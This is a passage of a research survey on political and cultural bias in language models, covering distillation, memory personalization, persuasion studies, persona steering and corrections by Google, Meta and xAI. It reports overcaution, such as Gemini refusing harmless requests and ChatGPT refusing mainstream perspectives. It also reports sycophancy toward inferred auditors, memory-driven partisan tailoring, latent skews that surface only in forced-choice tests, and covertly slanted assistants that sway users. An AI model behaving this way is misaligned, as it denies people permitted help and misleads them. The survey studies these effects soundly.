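Developers often train a small model on a larger model's answers, a method called distillation. Liu and colleagues tested whether the small model picks up the larger model's lean when none of the questions calls for an opinion. They trained pairs of Llama models to lean in opposite directions and had each answer 5,000 questions from one of three sets, which covered school maths, general knowledge and common sense. They then trained smaller models on the answers.

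The smaller models took on some of their teachers' leanings. For every set of questions used, models trained on a Democratic-leaning teacher's answers agreed with Democrats more, on average, than models trained on a Republican-leaning teacher's answers. The same was true for education and religion, for small models from a different family than the teacher, and for opinion questions the teacher had never seen in training.

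The test compares two small models, so it shows that a political lean can pass from one model to another, but not that the second model ends up strongly partisan. The teacher models also gave much more opinionated answers than a typical commercial model would on the questions they had learned. Still, the result weakens the suggestion that developers can find unwanted values by reading their example answers, because a team could check every maths solution and find nothing political.

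### When a skew goes and when it only goes quiet

Obedience training reliably removes a skew only if it includes material on the disputed question, such as examples that take each side about equally often. If the reward scores both sides equally and training penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, the skew stays. It grows if the reward also favours familiar answers, or if training pushes the model to give its most likely answer every time. A reward may happen to favour the other side and so shrink or reverse the skew, but developers can't count on this.

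Training can also hide a skew by teaching the model to avoid taking sides. Suppose a model argues against reducing immigration 60% of the time, argues for it 20% and stays neutral the other 20%. The developer then rewards neutral answers until they make up 98% of the total. If the reward treats the two sides alike, the remaining 2% still splits three to one against reducing immigration. Someone who asks an open question will almost always get a neutral answer and may conclude that the lean is gone. The lean could reappear when the model must answer in 30 words or take a multiple-choice test with no neutral option. Similarly, GPT-4o chose "no preference" between lives in different countries when the scale allowed it, but favoured some countries when it didn't.

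A model that no longer takes sides in its default answers is an improvement for people who ask it open questions, but much less of one for a business that uses it to choose which news stories to show. Itzhak and colleagues similarly distinguish the latent bias a model acquires in pretraining from the observed bias in its answers.

Liu and colleagues looked for leftover preferences in models that they had trained to lean one way and then the other. When they partly undid the last round of training, about half of these models' answers changed back, compared with 1% or fewer in models that had leaned the same way throughout. This is weaker evidence of leftover preferences than it looks, because undoing the last round moves a model back towards its earlier state by design.

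Training the models further on the other side's answers is a better test. After three rounds of training, models whose lean had reversed changed between 62% and 83% of their answers, while models whose lean had stayed the same changed 25% to 28%. After two rounds, the difference was much smaller, with the reversed models changing 35% to 37% of their answers and the others 20% to 26%. Telling the reversed models to give the other side's answer worked at most 6% of the time.

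The results were more mixed for models that the researchers had brought back to an even split, the balance most developers would want. Some easily returned to taking sides, and others did not. So a developer that finds an even split in its own tests cannot assume the balance will last if a customer trains the model further on one-sided opinions.

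## What instructions leave unsaid

Even a model that followed every instruction perfectly would have to choose among the answers an instruction allows, and its own tendencies would determine which one the user gets. These tendencies affect even people who say clearly what they want, because hardly anyone specifies everything.

### A letter about a cycle lane

Suppose a resident types: "Write a letter to my councillor about the proposed cycle lane on Station Road." That settles the recipient, the subject and the form, but the resident hasn't said:

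- whether the letter should support the lane, oppose it or ask for changes
- which consideration should come first, such as safety, pollution, parking or cost
- what evidence to use, such as accident records, a study of shop takings in another city or the resident's own experience
- whose interests to mention, when children cycling to school, shopkeepers, bus passengers and disabled drivers all have a claim and a short letter has room for two or three

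The model will probably write in favour of the lane. In the Swedish election study, no model wrote mostly against any of the 107 proposals when the request was neutral. A resident who opposes the lane will notice at once and ask for another letter, but the other three choices are easier to miss.

Suppose the resident adds "I support it", and that of 100 supportive letters the model might write, 60 lead with climate change, 25 with children's safety and 15 with trade for local shops (these numbers are invented). All 100 follow the instruction. If the resident then asks the model to leave out climate change, and this has no other effect, children's safety leads in 25 of the remaining 40 letters. Each instruction removes some answers without changing the odds among those that remain. Real instructions can also change those odds, because a request to leave out climate change may hint at the resident's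 politics.

Most research on writing tasks measures only which side a text takes. *IssueBench* (2025) combines 212 political issues, each framed in three ways, with 3,916 request templates taken from real use, to test whether the texts models write are consistently supportive, opposed or neutral on an issue. It would not detect that a model's supportive letters nearly always mention the climate and never mention disabled drivers.

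*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that different models give politically different answers to the same request. The researchers took political questions that people had asked ChatGPT and sent them unchanged to five newer models. Three other models then judged the answers to 883 of these questions. Most answers counted as neutral, from 64% for Mistral Large 3 to 81% for ChatGPT's original answers. Liberal answers outnumbered conservative ones for every model, by 6% of all answers for the original ChatGPT, 7% for Grok 4.1 Fast and 23.5% for Mistral. These figures are rough because the judges often disagreed with each other.

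### Longer tasks and more users

The resident could instead ask an AI agent, a model that carries out many steps by itself, to run a campaign about the cycle lane. The agent would have to choose which reports to read, which local groups to contact, which objections to answer and what to tell the resident at the end. Suppose the task involves 101 such choices, each independent and each favouring the same side 55% of the time. Each choice would be only slightly biased, but most of the choices would favour that side in about 84% of such campaigns.

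Real choices are not independent, since an agent that starts with a report from a cycling charity may go on to find more like it. The resident is also less likely to notice, because they can easily read a letter before sending it but can't easily tell which reports the agent never opened. Most of the evidence on political skews comes from single answers or short conversations, so the size of this effect in practice is unclear.

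A friend who helped with the letter would have biases too, and perhaps stronger ones. But if 1,000 residents each asked a different friend, many of those biases would cancel out. If the friends' leanings were independent and scattered around zero with a standard deviation of 10 points, their average would typically be about 10/√1000, or 0.3 points, from zero. If all the residents used one model with a lean of 2 points, the average would be 2 points, however many letters they sent. A councillor reading the letters might then conclude that voters care more about the climate, and less about parking, than they do.

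The contrast is less sharp in practice, because friends in the same town may read the same newspaper. Residents may also use different models, though this helps only if the models lean in different directions. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compared models from six companies and found no significant overall difference in how conversations with them changed people's opinions.

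### Balancing, refusing, asking and guessing

If a developer has the model give both sides to avoid the problem, the model still needs some way to pick them. This approach could suit someone who asks whether the cycle lane is a good idea, though not a letter to a councillor. A seemingly fair answer with one paragraph for cyclists and one for drivers leaves out people who want a bus lane, or a cycle lane one street over. Vivek, writing for Digital Trends, notes that a chatbot also has to decide whether "both sides" is useful or misleading. OpenAI's Model Spec gives guidance on this but doesn't specify whose acceptance of a view counts.

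People who organize public debates have the same difficulty. In a deliberative poll, randomly chosen citizens read balanced briefing papers and discuss a policy before giving their opinions. Hewitt and colleagues admire the method but concede that experts still have to choose what goes into the briefing papers. Aldahoul and colleagues go further and avoid the term "political bias" because they think nobody has defined political neutrality well enough to measure departures from it.

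If the model refuses to help with political letters, somebody has to decide whether a letter about a cycle lane or a pothole counts as political. Refusals can also favour one side. Motoki et al. (2025) found that ChatGPT repeatedly refused to write content representing some mainstream perspectives, citing concerns about misinformation and bias. Refusing all sides equally would still matter more to residents who struggle to write a letter without help.

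For a short letter, asking the user is probably the best approach, since one question reveals whether the resident supports the lane. But asking "Is your main concern safety or parking?" suggests that those are the main concerns, and people don't want to answer a long list of questions about a campaign. Cen, an MIT researcher who studied chatbots' answers during the 2024 election, suggested a compromise to Fortune (2025), in which the model starts with a fairly generic answer and lets the conversation shape what follows. This would help people who reply, but anyone who stops after the generic answer still gets a default.

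The model could also guess what the user thinks. ChatGPT's memory feature draws on earlier conversations to tailor new answers, even if the user never asked it to remember anything. According to Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), a model's picture of its user often follows stereotypes, and users may not know that the model has formed one. Someone who once asked how to fix a bike puncture might get a letter in favour of the bike lane, though some cyclists would rather keep the parking.

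Models may guess who is asking even without a memory of the user. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, argue that standard political questionnaires partly measure how models adapt to the kind of person they infer is testing them. If so, some of the left-leaning answers in published tests reflect a guess about the researchers' politics, and other users may get different answers.

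### ChatGPT's memory and the 2026 midterms

Researchers at Princeton University tested how memory affects ChatGPT's political answers before the American midterm elections of November 2026 (Algorithms+Elections Project, *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, 2026). Between October 31 and November 3, they recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races: Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine. Participants told the researchers their party and other details, which the researchers did not pass on to ChatGPT. Participants then installed a browser extension that sent political questions to ChatGPT through their own accounts.

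Political scientists had chosen the questions. Some asked where the candidates stood, what had happened at a local rally, or how tariffs had affected the country. Others asked for advice, such as whom to vote for in Texas if the cost of living matters most. The extension sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off, so that the researchers could separate the effect of memory from ordinary variation between answers.

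Two models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated the answers from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). They received all four answers to a question together, in random order, without being told which had used memory. The difference in slant between an answer with memory and one without was 0.12 standard deviations (about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale) larger than the difference between two answers without memory. With memory on, answers moved an average of 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own party.

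The judges found that ChatGPT made an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. In one, it recommended the Democratic candidate to a Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy. That answer was rated −3, while an answer without memory was rated 0. Most of the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasized, not from their tone or sources. Tameez (2026), summarizing the results for Nieman Lab, quotes the finding that answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

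The average shift is very small, and the researchers warn that their analysis is preliminary and the numbers may change. CITP Blog (2026) reposted the article on November 18 with the same figures and warning. The judges were themselves language models and may have leanings, although a constant lean would largely cancel out in the comparison of answers with and without memory. ChatGPT also often has access to a user's full name and approximate location with memory off, so the comparison may miss some personalization. The low rate of recommendations may not hold for other chatbots or other questions. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for NPR that chatbots were recommending candidates.

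### Whether memory replaces the developer's default

The Princeton figures suggest that memory shifts the model's default slant slightly rather than replacing it with one that depends only on the user. The average shift is 0.10 standard deviations, which the researchers convert to about 0.08 points. If ChatGPT's answer to some question had a slant of −0.5 without memory, that shift would give a Democrat about −0.58 and a Republican about −0.42.

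If the model's slant is the same for every user, it moves the average answer, however many people ask. If equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans ask, shifts of the same size towards each user's party don't change the average, but they move the two groups' answers apart.

Participants had not asked for answers that suited their party, and the Model Spec tells OpenAI's models not to infer that a user wants a particular perspective. OpenAI decided to build the memory feature, but there is no sign that anyone there wanted it to produce partisan answers. The shift therefore looks like a second unchosen value. Some of it may be helpful, though. If a user has often discussed a relative's insulin bills, an answer about the candidates should perhaps say more about drug prices, which could easily favour one party. The average shift does not show how much came from relevant information like this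 and how much from telling people what they like to hear.

### What happens when researchers slant a model on purpose

A model's default stance might have little effect on people who read its answers sceptically or already have firm opinions. In many experiments on this question, researchers gave the model hidden instructions to take a side, so the results don't measure the effect of an ordinary model.

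Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. The others used a GPT-3-based assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences and secretly favoured one side. People with the assistant were about twice as likely to argue for its side as people who wrote alone. The effect on their posts was d = 0.5, where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation.

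The assistant also affected what people said they believed. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant praised social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone (d = 0.22). The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction (d = 0.19). Only 10% of people who agreed with their assistant, and 30% of those who disagreed, noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced. But 86% of the full sentences it suggested took the assigned side, far more than for most defaults researchers have measured.

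In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 Democrats and Republicans talked to a version of GPT-3.5 that was secretly liberal, secretly conservative or neutral. On little-known policies that liberals usually support, participants in both parties who used the conservative version had about four times the odds of a more conservative shift as those who used the neutral one. Participants also divided a city budget, asked the model for feedback and then revised their figures. Democrats who used the conservative version cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5 points.

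Members of both parties also became more favourable to the policies that liberals usually support after talking to the neutral version. The model's ordinary default may have caused this, but so could learning anything at all about an obscure policy. The two explanations can't be separated because every participant talked to some version of the model.

### What ordinary defaults do to opinions

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o's summaries of historical events can shift readers' opinions slightly even without a hidden instruction to take sides. They had 1,912 Americans read about a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968, either in Wikipedia summaries or in accurate summaries by GPT-4o. Readers of GPT-4o's default summaries gave more liberal opinions on related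 issues than Wikipedia's readers did, by 0.10 points on a five-point scale (d = 0.14). Deliberately liberal summaries had twice the effect (d = 0.28), and deliberately conservative ones moved readers the other way (d = −0.13). The study covers only two events, and because Wikipedia has its own emphasis, the default effect measures the difference between two sources rather than GPT-4o's distance from neutrality.

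Hewitt and colleagues asked 4,088 Americans to talk with one of six models, none of which had been instructed to persuade. Participants discussed either one of 12 policy topics or, as a control, travel. About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views, and their opinions on American politics moved by an average of 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10. That average counts movement in either direction, including changes that might have happened anyway. The shifts were larger than in the control group but modest compared with those in earlier studies where models were told to persuade.

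Average opinion tended to move in the same direction as in deliberative polls on the same proposals, which Hewitt and colleagues consider a good sign. But the deliberative polls had brought people's opinions closer together, and the conversations with models did not. One explanation they suggest is that models tell users what they want to hear more than people with opposing views would, though they did not test this.

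Aldahoul and colleagues found no effect of ordinary defaults. In their trial, 1,523 Americans had three-minute conversations with models about gun control, immigration, policing and taxes, and then supported or opposed a proposal. For each topic, the researchers used the models that had been furthest to the left or right in their earlier tests. When these models simply discussed the topic, the average shift towards the model's side was −0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. When the researchers told the models to argue for a side, the effect was 10.6 points larger. The 3.5-point effect reported in the abstract pools both kinds of conversation, so it is a poor measure of the effect of ordinary use.

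These results are compatible. Aldahoul and colleagues recorded only support or opposition, which could miss small shifts that a longer scale would detect. Most Americans also probably have firmer views on gun control than on a strike in 1919. The trial rules out a large effect on the issues it covered, but an effect of about one point would be within its margin of error. Karell suggests in AlphaGalileo's *AI’s hidden bias* that modest effects could compound in people who use chatbots often. They could also fade within days, and experiments that measure opinions right after a single session cannot show which happens.

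## Whether users can steer a model to another group's opinions

A user who finds a default answer too liberal, too secular or too American can ask for a different one. This usually works if the user already knows which side they want. In the Swedish election study, models nearly always argued against a proposal when told to. But many people ask a model for help because they don't yet know what the answer should be. They need the model to start from an outlook like theirs, which is much harder to get.

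The simplest method is to describe a person or group in the prompt, for example by telling the model to answer as a Republican would. Users can also write in the language a group speaks, hoping that the model will draw on what speakers of that language have written. Fine-tuning on survey data, which takes more work, means training the model further on a group's answers to past polls so that it can predict the group's answers to new ones.

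### Matching the average and matching the spread

Suppose a group answers a question about immigration on a scale from 1 (cut it sharply) to 5 (increase it sharply), and two models try to answer as its members would. The numbers are invented:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 30% | 10% | 20% | 10% | 30% | 3.0 |
| Model A | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 3.0 |
| Model B | 35% | 15% | 20% | 10% | 20% | 2.65 |

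Model A gets the average exactly right but never voices the opinions of the 80% of members who didn't choose 3. Model B misses the average by 0.35, yet it gives every opinion in roughly the right proportion. Researchers often measure this with the total variation distance,

½ Σ |pₖ − qₖ|,

where pₖ is the share of people who chose option k and qₖ is the share of the model's answers that did. It is the share of answers that would have to move to another option to make the two rows match. For Model A it is 0.8, and for Model B it is 0.1.

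The spread matters to users as well as pollsters, even though a single user sees only one answer. If a million members of this group asked Model A to answer as one of them, they would all get the same moderate opinion. A model can also err in the other direction by producing a caricature, which exaggerates whatever sets a group apart and leaves out the members who disagree.

### Simulated American voters

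Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) made the most optimistic case for steering in *Out of One, Many*. They argued that GPT-3 contains many biases rather than one, so the right description can bring out the opinions of very different groups. They used participants' answers to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey, to write a short first-person background for each person, covering race, age, churchgoing, ideology, party and other traits. GPT-3 then completed a sentence about how that person had voted.

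GPT-3's simulated votes gave Mitt Romney 39.1% in 2012, compared with 40.4% among the participants. They gave Donald Trump 43.2% in 2016, compared with 47.7% among the participants, and 47.2% in 2020, compared with 41.2%. The simulated vote matched the real person's vote in 85% to 89% of cases, even in the 2020 election, which took place after GPT-3's training text ended.

These backgrounds included the person's party and ideology, which are enough to guess most American votes. GPT-3's predictions matched the actual votes of 97% of strong partisans but only 53% to 62% of independents who leaned towards neither party, not much better than chance. In a harder test, GPT-3 was given eleven of a person's survey answers and predicted the twelfth. The links between answers were about as strong as in the real data, which is better evidence that the model had learned how Americans' opinions are related.

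Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) tried something similar with ChatGPT in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* and were much less impressed. They described 7,530 participants from the same survey and had the model rate 11 groups, such as Muslims, conservatives and the Democratic Party, from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) as each participant would. The overall averages were close to the real ones, but the spread was too narrow. The gap between a person's ratings of their own party and the other party varied only about half as much among simulated people as among real ones.

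The averages were also less accurate within each party than overall. Simulated Democrats liked liberals more and conservatives less than real Democrats did, often by 10 to 20 points, and simulated Republicans showed similar exaggerations. These errors partly cancelled out in the overall figures. When Bisbee and colleagues used the simulated answers to estimate how traits such as age or education relate to people's ratings, 48% of the estimates differed significantly from those based on real answers, and about a third of the differing estimates had the opposite sign.

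The two studies may disagree partly because they used different kinds of model. Argyle and colleagues used a base model, while the other study used ChatGPT, which had gone through post-training, a process that tends to narrow a model's answers. Predicting which of two candidates someone chose is also easier than predicting how warmly they feel about Muslims.

ChatGPT's answers also changed without warning. Bisbee and colleagues ran the same prompt in April 2023 and again in July, after OpenAI updated the model. On average, a rating of 20 in April became about 34 in July. A description that works for a user may therefore stop working when the company updates the model.

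### Steering towards 22 groups

Santurkar and colleagues tested steering on 500 contentious OpinionQA questions and 22 American groups, including Republicans, Jews and Southerners. They identified the group to the model through an answer to an earlier survey question, a short biographical statement, or an instruction to pretend to be a member. For each question they counted only the wording that worked best. This makes the models look easier to steer than they would be for a real user, who would not know which wording that was.

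Most of the models moved closer to the group they were imitating, but only modestly. The match generally improved by a similar amount for every group, so steering did not remove any of the gaps between well and badly represented groups. A conservative could therefore get a better match by identifying as one, but still a worse match than a liberal who did the same.

### Naming a country or changing the language

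Tao and colleagues told models to answer as an average person born and living in each of 107 countries and territories. With GPT-4o, this reduced the average distance between the model and a country on their map of cultural values from 2.42 to 1.57. It brought GPT-4o closer to 71% of the countries, and two other versions of GPT-4 closer to 78% and 81%.

| Country or territory | GPT-4o's distance by default | Distance when told to answer as a local |
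|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |

The remarkable change for Jordan supports the defence, because Jordan was the country furthest from the default. Finns would have got a much better match by not mentioning Finland. The result for Taiwan is worse for the defence, because the default already suited people there poorly and mentioning Taiwan made the match worse. The map also shows only each country's average, so even the Jordanian answers might have had far too little variety.

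A model asked to answer as another group can exaggerate that group's opinions. Durmus and colleagues asked an Anthropic model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. By default it called this unacceptable only 0.8% of the time, although about 31% of both Americans and Russians do. When they asked how someone from Russia would respond, it answered "unacceptable" 73.9% of the time and "morally acceptable" only 0.5% of the time, compared with 42.1% of Russians who chose "morally acceptable". It justified its answer by citing traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity. Across all the questions, naming a country did make the model's answers more like that country's, so the average match can improve even when the model exaggerates a country's views on a particular question.

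Durmus and colleagues also translated the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, but the models' answers did not become most like those of people who speak these languages. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, however, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) found that writing prompts in the language of the original questionnaire steered models towards a country's opinions better than existing methods did. The studies covered different models and countries, so both results may be right.

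Even where prompting in a group's language steers a model toward that group's opinions, it does so imprecisely. Arabic, English and Spanish are each spoken in many countries with different values, and many people have to write in English at work. Prompting in a language can also elicit opinions other than its speakers' own, such as those of Chinese state media.

### Describing a group's opinions and acting them out

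Santurkar, Durmus and their colleagues measured opinions by the probability a model gave to each option. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) compared this method with having the model write out 30 answers in a row and with having it state the percentages directly. They tested five models on political opinions, international surveys and people's interest in books. They steered the models with descriptions of groups, sometimes adding the group's real answers to similar questions.

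When GPT-4 stated the percentages, their average total variation distance from the real answers was 0.229. The distance was 0.278 when measured from 30 written answers and 0.550 when measured from option probabilities. Giving every option an equal share would have scored 0.363, so GPT-4 did better than that with the first two methods and worse with option probabilities. Earlier studies probably underestimated what models know about groups.

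The gap between 0.229 and 0.278 suggests that GPT-4 could describe a group's opinions better than it could act them out. Some of this gap comes from the small sample of 30 answers, since even 30 draws from the true distribution would have scored 0.115. But *Speak vs. Know* (2026) found a similar result when it steered models towards 66 countries, where asking for the percentages gave the best match.

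A user who wants to know what Jordanians think should therefore ask the model how opinion in Jordan divides, rather than ask it to answer as a Jordanian. This works well for factual questions about a group, but it is less useful to a Jordanian who wants help with an essay, because the model still has to choose a position and what to emphasize.

### Training on survey answers

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained four base models to predict how groups of Americans answer polls. Their dataset, SubPOP, pairs 3,362 questions with the answers of 22 groups. The training minimizes

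Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / qₖ),

where pₖ is again the share of the group that chose option k, and qₖ is the probability the model gives it. This penalizes a model heavily for leaving out an opinion that many members hold. If 30% of a group chose an option and the model gives it 1%, that option adds 0.3 × ln 30, or about 1.02, to the total. If the model gives it 20%, the option adds only 0.12.

On OpinionQA questions that the models had not seen, prompting alone did little for the smallest model. The Wasserstein distance between its answers and those of the real respondents was 0.173, compared with 0.178 for an even spread over the options. Training reduced the distance to 0.106. For the largest model, Llama 3 70B, training reduced it from 0.138 to 0.094. Even two survey samples of the same group would differ by about 0.031, so training removed a little over 40% of the largest model's avoidable error.

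The models also improved for groups that were not in the training data, such as people over 65, and they responded to the group named in the prompt. After training, the smallest model's answers for college graduates were closer to those of people with similar education than to those of people who had not finished school. Before training, naming the group had not had this effect.

Suh and colleagues' results are the strongest evidence that steering can reproduce a group's spread of opinion, but they are of little use to ordinary users of a chat assistant, who can't retrain it. A company or government could retrain it for them, but would then choose which groups to include. Suh and colleagues trained their models to fill in surveys, so the results do not show that the same models would write a letter as a member of the group might.

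### Tests of recent models

The evidence on models from 2026 is mixed and depends heavily on what researchers ask the model to do. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, Imam (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 a country's overall answers to a survey question and asked them to estimate how groups within it, such as young women, answered. Among 382 differences between a group and its country that were too large to be sampling noise, the Claude models got the direction right 79% to 83% of the time (an estimate equal to the national figure counted as half right). A model that Imam had fine-tuned on European statistics scored 84%, which was not clearly better. The Claude models' strong results are fairly credible because Imam's company sells a product based on the fine-tuned model and so had little reason to favour its competitors.

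*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) had six models, including GPT-6-sol and Claude Haiku 5.5, answer eight questions as 640 invented people. The best model got the direction of demographic differences right in 51 of 110 comparisons, and the worst in 29. The models in Imam's test started from the correct national figure and only had to estimate how a group differed from it. The models in this study had to play individuals, and a model that gives every persona the same answer will show no differences between groups.

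Two more papers point to the same weakness. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) found that GPT-5.4's simulated survey samples differed meaningfully from human ones with both a quick method and a slower one. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports that, in a test on the European Social Survey, adding a person's country raised the typical correlation between simulated and real national averages from −0.03 to 0.52. According to Imam, who cites the same test, further details about the person did not change what the model inferred from the country. A Finn who tells a model that they differ from most Finns may therefore see little change in its answers.

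### When a label moves the model the wrong way

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* tested how far personas can shift a model's political answers, but did not compare the results with real people's answers. Seven open models took the political compass test as 200,000 invented people, such as a historian from Ankara or a Sri Lankan athletics coach. Most results stayed in the left-libertarian quarter, where the models also scored without a persona. Results from the largest models covered up to 49% of the chart, while those from the smaller models covered 14% to 35%.

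The researchers then added a political label to each persona. "Right-authoritarian" moved every model in the intended direction. Llama 3.1 70B moved 4.7 points to the right on the 20-point economic axis and 7.2 points towards authority on the social one. "Left-libertarian" had smaller effects on the large models, which were already on that side. But it moved three of the four small models to the right on economics, one of them by 2.8 points.

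These shifts are large, so a model's default lean is not fixed. They are much weaker evidence that users can get an accurate account of another group's opinions, because few people would call themselves right-authoritarian and the study did not check whether people with such views would answer as the models did. GPT-5.1 showed a similar pattern in a small follow-up, so the effect is probably not limited to open models.

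### What the defence requires of users

For the defence to work, a user has to notice the skew, want a different answer, be able to say what they want, and then get it. Each step loses some people. If 30% of users noticed a skew, half of those wanted to change it, 80% of those could describe an alternative and the model portrayed it well 70% of the time, only about 8% of users would end up with the answer they wanted. (These figures are invented.)

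The evidence suggests that users often don't notice a model's slant. Most people who used Jakesch and colleagues' deliberately slanted writing assistant did not notice the slant, and most default leans are milder. American readers did see a slant when Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had them compare answers from different models, but chatbot users normally see only one answer to a question.

There is less evidence on whether users want to change a model's default opinions. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* cites research suggesting that people tend to treat models' answers as authoritative and rarely look for other perspectives. They may know about a model's lean and accept it, in which case they have little to complain about, or they may never have found out about it. Usage data could help distinguish these explanations only if it recorded what users knew about the lean.

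Users who can name a position can steer a model most easily, because models are good at arguing for whatever they are told to. Users who can only describe themselves have less success. Bisbee and colleagues found that nearly all of ChatGPT's accuracy on political subjects came from the person's party, ideology and interest in politics. Age, race, education and income were poor substitutes, so self-description works for committed partisans but not for people whose opinions don't follow a party. Adding more detail doesn't reliably help. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) found that rich personas built from unrelated data rarely did better than basic demographics, mainly because they described the wrong people. They helped substantially once the researchers matched them to the right groups.

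How fairly the model then portrays a group depends on the group and the task. Recent models can often estimate how a group's opinions differ from the national average, but there is no good evidence that they can speak for its members without understating the differences among them. Better prompts helped only partly in Khan and colleagues' tests. Users also have trouble catching errors about people unlike themselves. A Russian would probably object to being told that nearly three-quarters of Russians condemn sex before marriage, but a Canadian who asked what Russians think might believe it.

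## Developers who corrected a skew on purpose, from Gemini to Grok

Few users change a skew for themselves, so a developer may try to change it for all of them. Google, Meta and Elon Musk's company xAI have each tried this publicly, with very different results.

### Google's pictures of people

Early image generators tended to draw the same kind of person whenever a request left the choice open, such as a white man when somebody asked for a chief executive. Google wanted to avoid this in the image feature it added to its Gemini app in early February 2024. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan explained that Gemini has users all over the world, and that someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may not want to see only one ethnicity. Google therefore tuned the feature to show a range of people,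 though Raghavan did not describe how.

The app also put this variety into pictures of the past. According to *Google Gemini will let you create AI-generated people again*, the results included racially diverse Nazis. The app refused some harmless requests as well. Within three weeks of the launch, Google stopped it from making any pictures of people. Raghavan apologized and said the problems happened because the tuning had not allowed for requests that clearly shouldn't produce a range of people, and because the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and treated innocuous prompts as sensitive.

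Raghavan wrote that a request for "a Black teacher in a classroom" should produce exactly that, and that pictures of people in a particular historical setting should be accurate. The first requirement is ordinary instruction-following. The second is harder because a request for German soldiers in 1943 doesn't mention race, but anyone who knows the history can infer it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 950 of every 1,000 requests for pictures of people leave ethnicity open and the other 50 imply it through context. A rule that always adds variety could improve most of the pictures and still spoil those 50, which are the ones people will post online.

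About six months later, Google announced that Gemini would generate pictures of people again, on August 28 according to Axios' *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024). Google wrote in *New in Gemini* that paying users would get the feature first, in English, with a newer image model called Imagen 3. The company cited technical improvements, better test sets and exercises in which testers try to make the system fail. It still ruled out photorealistic pictures of identifiable people and any pictures of minors. Google did not explain in the announcement what range of people Gemini should now show when asked for football players.

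### Llama 4 and the politics of the web

Meta was unusually direct about the skew it had inherited. It wrote in *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), which introduced its new models on April 5, that all leading language models had historically leaned left on debated political and social topics because of the training data available on the internet. Web data is probably only part of the explanation. Ceron and colleagues found more left-leaning than right-leaning text in web corpora, but the example answers used to train Olmo 3 were much more one-sided.

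Meta wanted Llama to be able to set out both sides of a contentious issue without favouring either. Gizmodo's *Meta Says Its Latest AI Model Is Less Woke* connects this with Mark Zuckerberg's efforts to win over the Trump administration. That reading of Meta's motives is plausible, but it is not evidence of them. Meta described Llama 4's post-training in some detail but didn't say which part was supposed to reduce the model's political lean.

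In Meta's own tests, Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of prompts on debated topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3. Unequal refusals, in which a model refuses prompts from one side more often than the other, fell below 1% on a set of debated questions. Llama 4 also gave answers with a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3, and about as often as Grok.

The baseline rate is unpublished, so half of it could still be high. Grok is also an odd standard for neutrality, since its owner promotes it as a political alternative to other chatbots. The refusal figures are easier to interpret, but they measure how a model treats requests from each side, not which opinions it gives by default. A model can also avoid a task without refusing it, as Anthropic found when it tested Llama 4 for even-handedness later that year.

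Meta's correction may have had side effects. In Axios's *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025), the LGBTQ organization GLAAD said that Llama 4 sometimes mentioned discredited conversion therapy practices. GLAAD's remark doesn't show how often this happened or whether older models did the same. 404 Media's *Facebook Pushes Its Llama 4 AI Model to the Right* criticized Meta for writing about political lean instead of discrimination by AI systems on grounds of race, gender and nationality, which a large body of research has documented. Meta didn't address these criticisms in its announcement, but it acknowledged that it had more work to do and promised to further reduce the rate of strongly leaning answers.

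### Grok and the "politically incorrect" prompt

Musk has complained about Grok's answers since soon after xAI launched it in November 2023. He considers them too progressive and blames the mainstream material in its training data. In June 2025, a user of X, Musk's social network, objected when Grok described right-wing violence in America as deadlier than left-wing violence. Several studies support that claim, but Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. Grok also named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization. According to WUSF (2025), Musk promised to fix that answer by morning, and it changed to low fertility rates, one of his own concerns.

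Musk also considered changing the training data. As Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, he asked X users for "politically incorrect" facts to train Grok on. Their suggestions included claims that Michelle Obama is a man and that exposure to second-hand smoke isn't real.

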